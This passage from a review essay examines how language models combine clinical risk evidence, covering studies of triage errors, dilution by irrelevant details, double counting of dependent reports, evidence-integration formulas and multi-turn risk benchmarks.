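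The researchers counted triage as unsafe if a model recommended routine follow-up or self-care for a condition that threatened the patient's life or sight. GPT-5.2 did this in 7.0% of such cases when given full histories and in 42.9% when given only a fifth of the features. For GPT-5 mini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%.

More facts therefore led to more urgent advice. This pattern would appear if the models were accumulating evidence, but also if they followed the strongest-factor rule. Under that rule, one decisive fact, such as a headache that reached full strength within seconds, can be enough to trigger emergency care, and that fact has only a one in five chance of appearing in the shortest transcripts.

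Some of the drop in urgency is also rational. Most real headaches are harmless, so a model with little information should keep its risk estimate close to the low base rate. Roughly a fifth of the test cases were emergencies, far more than in ordinary practice, but the models had no information about this. Auger and Scott argue that a careful doctor would respond to missing information by asking questions or arranging tests. The models seldom did. One available answer was that it was inappropriate to decide on a test, but GPT-5.2 gave it only 13.8% of the time with the shortest transcripts.

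As with ketoacidosis, the models failed to act on a danger they had identified. For patients with bleeding around the brain who needed a lumbar puncture, both models advised against the procedure in every case that included 40% or fewer of the features, even when they had listed the bleeding as a possible diagnosis.

### When context should change what a symptom means

A symptom can also interact with the patient's other illnesses and treatments. A mild cough is usually harmless, but in someone taking a cancer drug that activates the immune system, it can be the first sign of dangerous inflammation in the lungs.

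Diao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, tested this kind of judgement with 40 bladder cancer scenarios. One version gave the model only the symptoms. The other added tumour findings that raised the patient's risk, such as cancer in the lymph nodes. The model was Qwen2-7B, a small 2024 model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

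| Result out of 40 | Symptoms only | With tumour findings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with experts | 21 | 28 |
| Undertriaged | 17 | 10 |

Adding the tumour findings moved the answers in the right direction, but a quarter of the patients still got advice that was not urgent enough. A model that raised the urgency whenever a case mentioned a serious cancer would improve in the same way, without relating the cancer to the symptoms. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed patients who had the same tumour findings but whose symptoms were still harmless. The remaining answers, presumably overtriage, numbered two in each version. That gives no sign of indiscriminate alarm, but it is a weak check if most of the cases were already urgent. Larger models agreed with the experts in 80% to 92.5% of cases when given the tumour findings, but Diao and colleagues do not report how those models did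 without them.

*Uncovering Bias and Variability in How Large Language Models Attribute Cardiovascular Risk* (Tin Nok Chan and Kwek, 2025), a much smaller pilot, found an apparent interaction between sex and smoking in the wrong direction. An older ChatGPT model judged women to be at higher cardiovascular risk than men when neither smoked, but men to be at higher risk when both did. In SCORE2, smoking multiplies a woman's hazard by more than a man's. A change in the model's answer when a factor is added therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the real interaction.

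### Noticing the signs and judging the urgency

A model can make a wrong triage decision because it missed a warning sign. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, scored the recognition of warning signs separately from the triage decision. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, worded as a patient would ask them and without requiring a multiple-choice answer. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians checked whether each answer identified all the essential warning signs and whether it recommended an acceptable level of urgency. An answer counted as acceptable overall if it did both and contained no serious error.

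| Emergency questions, out of 50 | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified every essential warning sign | 44 | 39 | 34 |
| Acceptable urgency | 42 | 36 | 31 |
| Acceptable overall | 39 | 34 | 29 |

Xiao and colleagues do not report how many answers identified every sign but got the urgency wrong, though the table shows there were at most five for each chatbot. An acceptable answer had to identify every sign, so subtracting the last row from the first gives the number of answers that identified them all but failed for another reason. The number of urgency errors could be lower than five because some of these answers may have failed for other reasons, such as bad advice about medicines.

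By the same arithmetic, ChatGPT-5.5 gave 11 unacceptable answers, and 6 of them omitted at least one warning sign. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the figures are 16 and 11, and for Grok 4.1 they are 21 and 16. Most failures on these emergencies therefore involved an incomplete list of signs, which leaves less room for a failure to combine signs that the model had already noticed. The physicians could score only what an answer said, though, so a model that took a sign into account without mentioning it would count as having missed it. (The urgency categories for the emergencies also leave a few answers unaccounted for, so that row is less reliable than the other two.)

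### Details that should not matter

If models average the evidence, adding harmless details should make a serious case seem less serious to them. People showed a similar dilution effect in Shanteau's bead experiments. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether such details affect estimates of a patient's risk of going into hospital. They created 50 fictional psychiatric patients with 15 relevant features each, then added as many as 50 irrelevant details, such as eye colour or a favourite season, five at a time. Four models scored every version five times under each of four wordings of the prompt, for a total of 44,000 scores.

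The scores moved further from their starting values as the details accumulated, but how reliably depended on the model. The trend met the researchers' strict significance threshold under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Panda and colleagues emphasise that the first five details caused the largest shift in every model, but I doubt this means much. They measured the absolute difference between a patient's average score with and without the details. That difference is zero by definition before any details are added, and random variation between runs makes it positive as soon as there is a second set of scores to compare. A model that ignored the details would also show its largest jump at the first step. Scoring the original profiles a second time would have shown how much of the jump was noise.

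Because the main result ignores direction, it also cannot be used to detect dilution, which should lower the scores of high-risk patients in particular. In their explanations, the models gave small weights to trivial facts, such as −0.2 for liking vegetables, −0.5 for being bilingual and +0.5 for having a driving licence. This resembles adding up too many factors more than averaging them. However, some prompts required the contributions to add up exactly to the score, which may have encouraged the models to put a number on everything. A few of the supposedly irrelevant details, including exercise and relationship status, do matter in psychiatry.

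One of the ChatGPT Health vignettes fits dilution better. A 27-year-old man says he has thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal blood tests, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. The recommended urgency stayed at 24–48 hours. The banner may come from a separate part of the product, so this is evidence about the whole system and not necessarily about the model's own estimate of risk.

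### Risk rated too high

Models also sometimes overestimate urgency. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, three models from 2024 gave the right level of urgency in 92% of their answers to 48 vignettes, and their most common mistake was to overestimate it. In 83 of the 128 responses where ChatGPT Health should have recommended staying at home, it recommended more urgent care, mostly a routine appointment.

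Missing information explains much of ChatGPT Health's overtriage. With symptoms alone, it overtriaged 95% of these harmless cases, compared with 34% when it also had measurements. For a young man with a sore throat, adding a negative strep test and a normal white cell count reduced the overtriaged responses from 13 of 16 to none. Missing facts made the advice for these harmless cases more urgent, whereas in the headache study they made the advice for emergencies less urgent. Both patterns would be expected if a model chooses a middling level of urgency when it has little evidence, even if it combines that evidence correctly.

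Suicide risk gives a more extreme example. For *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,515 posts by 237 people on a Reddit forum about suicide. They labelled each post with one of four levels: no explicit mention of suicide, suicidal thoughts, a plan or self-harm, and a suicide attempt. Models read a person's earlier posts and predicted the level of the next one. The shares below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

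| Model | Correct | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 81% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 73% | 4% |
| The researchers' own trained network | 49% | 11% | 40% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the language models, all of them now old, neglected protective factors, such as a supportive family or a way of coping with distress. A protective factor here is a finding with a likelihood ratio below 1. A model following the strongest-factor rule would ignore protective factors whenever the same posts also contained something alarming, and so would rate many moderate cases as severe. It would also underestimate the risk for a patient with several moderate warning signs and no protective factors.

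The study did not test this explanation on the language models. When the researchers removed the part of their own network that learns protective factors, its performance fell only slightly. The task may also have pushed the predictions up. A post counts as the highest level if it mentions a past attempt, so a model that has read about an attempt may predict that level again, even though the person's next post may not mention suicide. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding a protective factor to otherwise identical posts and checking whether the estimated risk falls.

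## Controlled experiments on combining evidence

Outside medicine, researchers can write problems in which they set the strength of every piece of evidence, or test every combination of a few cues. These experiments resemble real patient cases less than triage vignettes do, but they show more clearly which rule a language model follows when it combines facts.

### Evidence as a running sum

The standard is the Bayesian rule that gave the caller with the cough a risk of 35.5%: each finding adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, use this rule to measure how strongly a model responds to evidence. They ask for a probability after each new piece and call the change in log-odds its weight of evidence:

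weight of evidence = log-odds after − log-odds before

The experiments measure changes in a model's odds in decibans. Multiplying the odds by 10 adds 10 decibans, and multiplying them by 3 adds about 4.8. Each of the caller's three risk factors triples the odds, so each should raise the model's estimate by about 4.8 decibans, and all three together by about 14.3. The correct shifts are the same whatever the starting probability, so this measure separates a wrong base rate from a wrong response to the evidence.

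### Sixteen results about one hypothesis

Igoe and colleagues built problems from real results of cancer drug experiments, gene-editing screens and genetic studies. Each problem states a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 related results, some closely relevant and some barely relevant, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. A held-out experiment supplies the answer, and half of the hypotheses are true.

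On average, every model's estimates moved towards the truth as the results came in, but by very different amounts. The last column shows how the same movement would change an estimate of 50%.

| Model | Movement towards the truth after 16 results | A 50% estimate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning first | 4.4 decibans | 73% |
| Ibis0, a classifier the researchers trained | 3.7 decibans | 70% |
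| Claude Opus 5 | 1.4 decibans | 58% |

The model that changed its estimates most was also the least accurate. The researchers compared the models' updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Updates of the right size would give a slope of 1. Qwen3's slope was 0.13, so its updates were nearly eight times too large, and every other model also had a slope below 1. People in Edwards's experiments, by contrast, revised too little. Some of the models' apparent overreaction is noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the method counts that variation as a response to evidence.

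Claude Opus 5 thus overreacted to single results but still moved least overall. Both can be true because swings in opposite directions cancel out in the running sum.

These results don't identify the rule the models used, because the strongest-factor rule could also produce rising confidence, as with the headache transcripts. A better test gave the models a supporting result and a contradicting result, separately and then together. If a model adds, the joint weight equals the sum of the separate weights. Qwen3's joint weight differed from that sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost 6 in the odds. Qwen3 was clearly not adding, but the size of the error alone doesn't show whether it was averaging or using the strongest-factor rule, since both would produce an error here.

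Like a patient's history, this evidence is messy and of mixed relevance. But nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for each result, and the 50% base rate is far higher than for most medical emergencies. The clearest lesson for clinical risk is that models could rank patients reasonably well but still give inaccurate probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.75 and 0.74, but their probabilities were mostly too low and no more accurate than answering 50% every time. A simple formula that shifted and stretched the log-odds removed most of the error without changing the ranking.

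### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a general formula for how a model changes its mind when a tool, a document or a user suggests an answer. They tested it on twelve models in more than ten million trials. In plain terms it is

final log-odds = (1 + a) × prior log-odds + push towards the suggested answer

The prior log-odds measure how much more probable the model rated the suggested answer than an alternative before the suggestion. An ideal Bayesian gives them a weight, 1 + a, of exactly 1, so a = 0. On arithmetic problems, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models underweighted their prior log-odds.

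In one of the paper's problems, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a faulty calculator reports 137. Suppose a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 20 to 1, and the calculator's report should raise the log-odds of 137 by 2. An ideal Bayesian would then give 137 a 27% chance against 127. A model that gave its prior a weight of 0.4 would give 137 a 69% chance.

The table shows what happens when a model reapplies the formula for each new piece of evidence. It assumes a prior weight of 0.4 and a likelihood ratio of 3 for each piece.

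| Pieces of evidence | Correct, starting at 50% | By the law | Correct, starting at 2% | By the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 5.8% | 39% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 15.5% | 71% |
| 3 | 96% | 85% | 35.5% | 81% |

Using the same rule, the model seems to raise its estimate too little when it starts at 50% and far too much when it starts at 2%. Its estimate never passes 86%, however many pieces of evidence it receives. Applied this way, the law is a form of averaging, because each step moves the estimate part of the way towards a fixed value, much as Lopes described in people. Kawada and Kellis do find that successive pieces of evidence have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and that their order matters.

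It is unknown whether the law holds for clinical findings, because the weights were measured on arithmetic and a suggested answer is a different kind of evidence from a symptom. If it does hold, models would be most likely to overestimate risk when the danger is rare, the opposite of the undertriage in the asthma case.

They also found that models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer to a logic problem when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. In triage, ChatGPT Health similarly recognised ketoacidosis in most of its wrong answers but did not act on it.

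### Counting the same evidence twice

A model that adds up everything it reads can overestimate a risk when several findings have the same origin. Shao and colleagues tested models on problems with exact answers. In each problem, a hidden fact is either true or false, with a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two independent sources each give three reports about it. Each report has a 65% chance of being right, so its likelihood ratio is 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. The researchers used four levels of dependence between reports from the same source, on a scale where 0 means the reports err independently and 1 means they are copies of each other. The prompt states all of these numbers, so the models don't have to estimate them.

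The table's last column, calculated from the paper's weights, shows the correct probability that the fact is true when all six reports say it is and the starting probability is 50%.

| Dependence | Value of three agreeing reports from one source | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 77.5% |

A model that always treated the reports as independent would answer 97.6% in every row. The usual remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on four models, with 744 problems at each level of dependence, by telling them to use only the earliest report from each source.

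When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse. The average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Following the instruction causes an error of that size because it discards four of the six reports, so the two models must have been almost exactly right without it. This is strong evidence that some models can add up evidence correctly when they are told how strong it is and that it is independent.

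For Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, the instruction increased error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when they were copies. The improvement with copies would be expected if the model had been double counting, although the figure does not show the direction of its original errors. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule closely in only 165 of the 744 problems with independent reports, yet its answers improved slightly, so a model can benefit from the instruction without consistently following it. A less wasteful rule, which counts the majority view of each source as one report, would cause less than half the error when the reports are independent (0.019 instead of 0.045).

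Partly dependent findings are common in medicine, but patients' notes don't state how dependent they are. A model assessing a patient with pneumonia would first have to realise that bluish skin and a low oxygen reading have the same cause. The experiment, by contrast, gave the models that kind of knowledge in advance. For measurements with normally distributed errors, Shao and colleagues cite a formula in which k equally correlated measurements are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) independent ones, so three with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5.

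Models can distinguish some repetition from new evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented disputes in which sources disagree about a fact. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choice of answer by 2 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report shifted it by about 6. When the second speaker had a separate original record, the shift was 59 points.

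### Testing every combination of cues

A factorial design can test for interactions even when no correct answer exists. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend one of two matched products, one of which carried up to three sales cues: a claim of popularity, an expert recommendation and a warning of low stock. They then raised the price of that product until GPT-4o chose it only half the time, and used the price increase to measure the strength of the cues.

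This method avoids the ceiling on ordinary choices. In the main experiment, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time under six different conditions when prices were equal, yet those cues were worth anywhere from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. (Ratings from 0 to 100 have a related problem, since *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) shows that purely additive weights can look like an interaction on such a scale.)

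| Cues | Interaction, in percentage points of price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity and expert | +2.7 | −2.6 to 7.9 |
| Popularity and low stock | −0.6 | −4.1 to 2.8 |
| Expert and low stock | +4.4 | −5.9 to 14.6 |
| All three | −5.7 | −12.7 to 1.3 |

Buecheler and colleagues conclude that the effects are consistent with adding, though with only six pairs of products they cannot rule out moderate interactions. The result is also consistent with both shortcuts, averaging the cues and using only the strongest. A neutral sentence replaced every missing cue, so the number of sentences never changed and, as with Slovic's brokers, adding and averaging would look the same. Under the strongest-factor rule, the combined effect of two cues would fall short of the sum of their separate effects by the size of the weaker one. Similar claims about popularity and low stock had effects of only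 1.3% and 1.6% in the main experiment, so the expected shortfall for that pair is well within the interval. A clinical version of this test would need several fairly strong warning signs and a varying number of facts.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how hints about a user's race, gender or age combine to affect film recommendations. They added the hints to conversations with five small models, asked for five films, and measured how much the plots differed from those of films recommended after a neutral conversation. Hints about two traits together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

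For equally strong cues, the strongest-factor rule predicts a combined effect of half the sum of the separate effects, and adding predicts the full sum. Anderson's version of averaging, with a neutral starting value that counts as much as each cue, predicts exactly two thirds, provided the model ignores the neutral filler in the conversations with one cue. The match with the measured effect may be a coincidence. The measure counts any change in the list of films as an effect, whatever its direction, so adding two separate effects counts background variation twice. This double counting probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the share of films that fit stereotypes of both groups also rose by less than the sum.

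Inside the models, the signals from the two hints largely added up, which suggests that some of the combined effect was lost between these internal signals and the answer. Yan and colleagues also found a few interactions. In Llama-3-8B, for example, hinting that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of race-stereotyped films by 26 percentage points when the other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 when they suggested a man. Few such interactions remained significant after statistical correction, and they differed between models. Film recommendations have no correct answer, so the study has little direct bearing on clinical risk. It does show that a model's output can combine cues less fully than its internal signals do.

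Zhang and colleagues also used a factorial design, crossing the past reliability of the sources, the quality of the current evidence and whether the reports came from separate records. If a design like this shows no interaction, the model may be adding the cues, but it may also be barely using them. Several models barely used some of the cues in this study:

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices when the sources swapped records | Effect of independent reports |
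|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |

One source had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. When there are two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no evidence, so a model that treated these records as the sources' true accuracy would always choose the better source's answer. GPT-6 Sol did this, while Qwen3.8 ignored the difference even though it could identify the better source.

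GPT-6 Sol's results look most like the strongest-factor rule. Independence hardly affected its choices when the other cues also varied, but shifted them by 42 points in a separate comparison. However, a choice between two answers can't show whether the model used only the strongest factor, because once one cue decides the answer, a smaller contribution from another doesn't change it. Triage categories can hide smaller contributions in the same way. The more important result for clinical risk is that a model can identify a warning sign when asked about it and still give it no weight in the decision.

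*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) examines a topic closer to health, how identity traits affect the answers of 13 open models on anxiety and depression scales. Under the main wording, the joint effect of being transgender and queer was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in most models. But the direction of the interaction changed with the wording, which affected the answers more than identity did. An analysis that ignored differences in wording could produce false interactions, with an error rate of up to 23.5% in one model.

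### Formulas, instructions and training

If models understand single findings better than they combine them, a program can do the combining. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, built such a system for forecasting:

1. Historical data supply the base rate where they exist. Otherwise the model estimates it before seeing any evidence.
2. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time, without the others, and labels how strongly it supports or opposes each outcome.
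3. The program converts the labels into likelihoods and keeps one item from each group that shares a source.
4. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the remaining items.

Given the same evidence, LEAP was better than a single overall judgement on most measures of accuracy and calibration. People benefited from a similar division of labour in the 1977 experiment by Eils, Seaver and Edwards. LEAP can also leave out one item of evidence and recalculate, which shows exactly how much that item contributed.

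This approach has a weakness for patients, because some findings mean little on their own. For example, if the model were given the asthma patient's carbon dioxide reading without the diagnosis, it would assign the reading too low a likelihood ratio, and no formula could recover the interaction afterwards. The question would have to include the asthma, or the system would have to treat the two facts as one piece of evidence. Keeping one item per source also loses information, as Shao and colleagues measured, because partly independent reports together contain more than any one of them alone.

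Instructions can help a model use cues that it detects but doesn't otherwise use. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, which raised the effect of source reliability on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 percentage point to 26. Arranging the facts in a structured record made no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64 points. None of these changes had much effect on a smaller Qwen model's use of source reliability.

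Training can improve how a model combines evidence beyond the task it was trained on. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian assistant that learns a user's preferences from the flights they choose. The models improved on this task and on other recommendation tasks. Imitating the Bayesian assistant worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the assistant is sometimes wrong when it has little evidence.

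Igoe and colleagues instead rewarded Qwen3 for probabilities that were close to the actual outcomes. In the version that answers without reasoning first, this raised the slope of its updates from 0.13 to 0.89 and cut its error on pairs of supporting and contradicting results from 7.5 decibans to less than 1. They also trained classifiers on two of the three fields and tested them on the third. These classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking, so they had learned a better probability scale without learning which evidence matters in the new field. Even the better scale may not transfer to patients, because half of the hypotheses in every field were true, and a model trained on them could have learned a base rate of 50%.

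## Tests in which risk information arrives in steps

The triage vignettes gave a model all the facts in one message, but people rarely talk that way. The caller with the cough might begin with her fever, mention the steroid tablets only if someone asks about medicines, and bring up the stairs at the end. The order makes no difference under the Bayesian rule, so her risk should still reach 35.5%.

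A model can now go wrong in three ways. It can fail to ask about medicines, so that the steroids never come up. It can be told about them early and not use them ten messages later, which amounts to forgetting even if the words are still in its input. Or it can use all three facts but combine them badly, for example by keeping too close to an early estimate that the case is mild. Failing to ask and forgetting lead to the same answer, because the correct estimate from fever and breathlessness alone is 15.5%, and a model that combined those two facts perfectly would leave her at home. A wrong final answer therefore doesn't show which failure caused it.

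### Several risks in one conversation

The largest test of this kind is *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026), which tested 33 models in 125 configurations. The configurations differed in their instructions and in how much the model reasoned before replying. Each one talked to the same 200 simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, for up to 20 turns. Forty patients had no active risk. The other 160 had one or more of four risks (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse) and revealed them gradually.

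GPT-4o also scored the conversations, using 47 items in seven areas. One area, clinical judgement, covers whether the model recognises a risk and interprets it properly. Another, risk exploration, covers whether it asks about topics such as immediate danger, past episodes and sources of protection. The other five concern ethics, support, psychological knowledge, culture and boundaries. On 151 transcripts that clinicians had also rated, GPT-4o matched their consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%.

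| Active risks | Vignettes | Mean overall score | Lowest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 39 | 96.89 | 82.09 |
| Two | 43 | 96.48 | 75.85 |
| Three | 42 | 96.29 | 76.14 |
| Four | 36 | 96.40 | 78.19 |

The mean score fell by only 0.49 points between one risk and four. Of the 125 configurations, 88 scored lower with four risks. Vowels and colleagues warn against reading this as a uniform penalty, because the effect varied between configurations and was small compared with the differences among them.

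The overall score can also hide changes in individual areas. Clinical judgement averaged 99.8 and ranged from 77 to 100, whereas risk exploration averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93. The published averages suggest that the seven areas count about equally. If so, a 3.4-point fall in risk exploration alone would produce the whole 0.49-point drop, but the breakdown by number of risks covers only the overall score, so it cannot show whether this happened. The scoring also leaves out items that a conversation never reached, so a model that spent its 20 turns on two risks and never got to safety planning for the others would lose no points for the omission. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that 20 turns were sometimes too few when several risks emerged.

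K-Bench scores how a model conducts a conversation. It does not ask for an estimate of the patient's combined risk, and nobody could supply a precise correct value because known factors predict suicide so weakly. The results are good evidence of how well models ask about risk factors, but weak evidence of how well they combine them. A model can get full marks for asking sensibly about drinking and about suicidal thoughts without considering whether the drinking makes the thoughts more dangerous.

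The project also has company ties. Kivira Health, a British company, paid for the engineering of the test platform. Its chief technology officer, Matthew Vowels, led the study with his spouse, Laura Vowels. Another author worked as a consultant for Kivira Health and has since joined OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 got the highest overall score. Vowels and colleagues state that this author finished his part before the move and that OpenAI was not involved. They keep the vignettes, transcripts and scoring prompts private so that developers cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

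An older experiment found a much clearer change as risk factors were added. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, wrote conversations in which each message introduced exactly one of seven suicide risk factors from the meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. Forty-three therapists and trainees played five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed the factors in a different order. The participants reworded the prepared statements and labelled 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025.

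OLMo's replies became less likely to invite further talk as a conversation went on. When a message disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 5% if the message came first and 0.8% if it came seventh. But the odds that OLMo explicitly acknowledged the risk rose by 62% about every two messages. For a message about past suicidal thoughts, the chance of acknowledgement would rise from 27% at the start to about 61% by the seventh message. The two trends suggest that the problem lay more in inviting further talk than in recognizing the risk.

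However, each message both added a risk factor and lengthened the conversation. OLMo might wind down any long conversation, or grow more explicit about risk simply because the subject keeps coming up. Testing conversations of the same length with fewer risk factors would have separated these explanations from a response to the added risk factors. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model, and others may behave differently.

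People may also hint that they are in danger rather than say so. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) used 17 scripted conversations with people caring for relatives to compare explicit signals, such as "I want to die", with masked ones, such as stockpiling pills.

| Model | Explicit signals detected | Masked signals detected | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3% | 31.2% | 85.1% |
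| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 42.5% | 12.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 6.5% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.2% | 5.3% | 91.8% |

The models kept track of earlier details well, so at face value forgetting was not the main problem. Some masked signals depend on combining facts. A stock of pills is ordinary in the home of someone with dementia, but alarming if the exhausted daughter who collected them sees no way out. Other signals are single remarks that a model could fail to notice, and the detection rates don't separate the two kinds.

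These scores are provisional. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only judge, each model went through each scenario once, and Madad had not yet compared the scores with human ratings. The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the published rules, under which missing an explicit crisis sets every score for that conversation to zero. The three models that missed most of the explicit crises still have overall scores of 73% to 76%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their detection rates are weak evidence about current models.

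### Revising an earlier estimate

A hospital patient's condition can change every few hours, and whoever reassesses it has both new measurements and an earlier judgement to consider. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) tested how each influences a model's estimates. The study used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated the chance that the patient would go on a ventilator within the next day, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added. The researchers supplied the data each time, so the model did not have to request any.

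Showing Qwen3-8B, the main model, its previous assessment made 46% of its later estimates less accurate and 30% more accurate. Its average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Seven other open models also had higher average errors when shown their earlier assessments, and the larger models were not consistently better.

Zeng and Zhang then kept a patient's data fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate shown to Qwen. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. In a second set of patients, for whom Qwen predicted the need for drugs that support blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points. The prompt included data from the previous 24 hours, which at these time points covered the whole stay in intensive care. An earlier estimate based on part of those data should therefore have had little influence, but Qwen's new estimate was roughly a weighted average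 in which the earlier one counted for about 30%.

In the reverse experiment, the earlier assessment stayed fixed and the breathing measurements changed. The table gives the average change in Qwen's estimate, in percentage points.

| Size of the change in breathing | Worsening | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

The estimates nearly always moved in the right direction, and larger changes in breathing moved them further. Repeating known information changed the average estimate by only 0.7 points, so Qwen was not simply reacting to extra text. However, bad news moved the estimates more than good news did.

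Part of this gap arises because an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available. Worsening still had the larger effect for moderate and strong changes, though not for subtle ones. With strong changes, the imbalance was greatest among patients whose earlier estimates were lowest, which is the opposite of what the Bayesian rule predicts. Under that rule, a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a 20% risk to 56%, which is 45% of the way to certainty, while a ratio of 1/5 lowers it to 4.8%, which is 76% of the way to zero. The imbalance therefore looks real, provided that the matched changes in breathing were equally strong evidence, but nobody measured whether they were.

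Telling Qwen to assess the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong, reduced the influence of that assessment by less than 1.5 points. Neither instruction lowered the average error, and the warning raised it slightly.

This design isolates revision well, but the controlled experiments all used Qwen3-8B, a small model. Even without the earlier assessment, it predicted which patients would need a ventilator only slightly better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.545. A model that used the measurements better might rely less on the earlier assessment.

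### Script concordance tests

Medical educators use the script concordance test to assess how candidates revise a judgment when they get new information. The candidate reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Examiners compare the rating with those of experienced doctors. In effect, the candidate estimates the direction and rough size of a likelihood ratio without stating the ratio itself.

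*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) linked such questions into sequences based on 194 real emergency cases. Each case had three to five possible diagnoses. At every step, the model received a new finding, rated its effect on a diagnosis and ranked all the diagnoses again. Two emergency physicians rated the same steps, and a third settled their disagreements. The task is hard even for specialists, since the two physicians chose exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

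The table shows the range across eight models. Agreement on ratings is a weighted kappa, and agreement on rankings is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. In the last column, the models also saw a physician's explanation of what the latest finding meant.

| Measure | Finding only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on each rating | 0.54–0.69 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Agreement on rankings along the way | 0.53–0.65 | 0.70–0.79 |
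| Correct final diagnosis | 50–70% | 71–86% |

The explanations added no new facts about the patient, so part of the problem was interpreting individual findings before combining them. Mehandru and colleagues point out that the explanations may also have revealed which diagnosis mattered.

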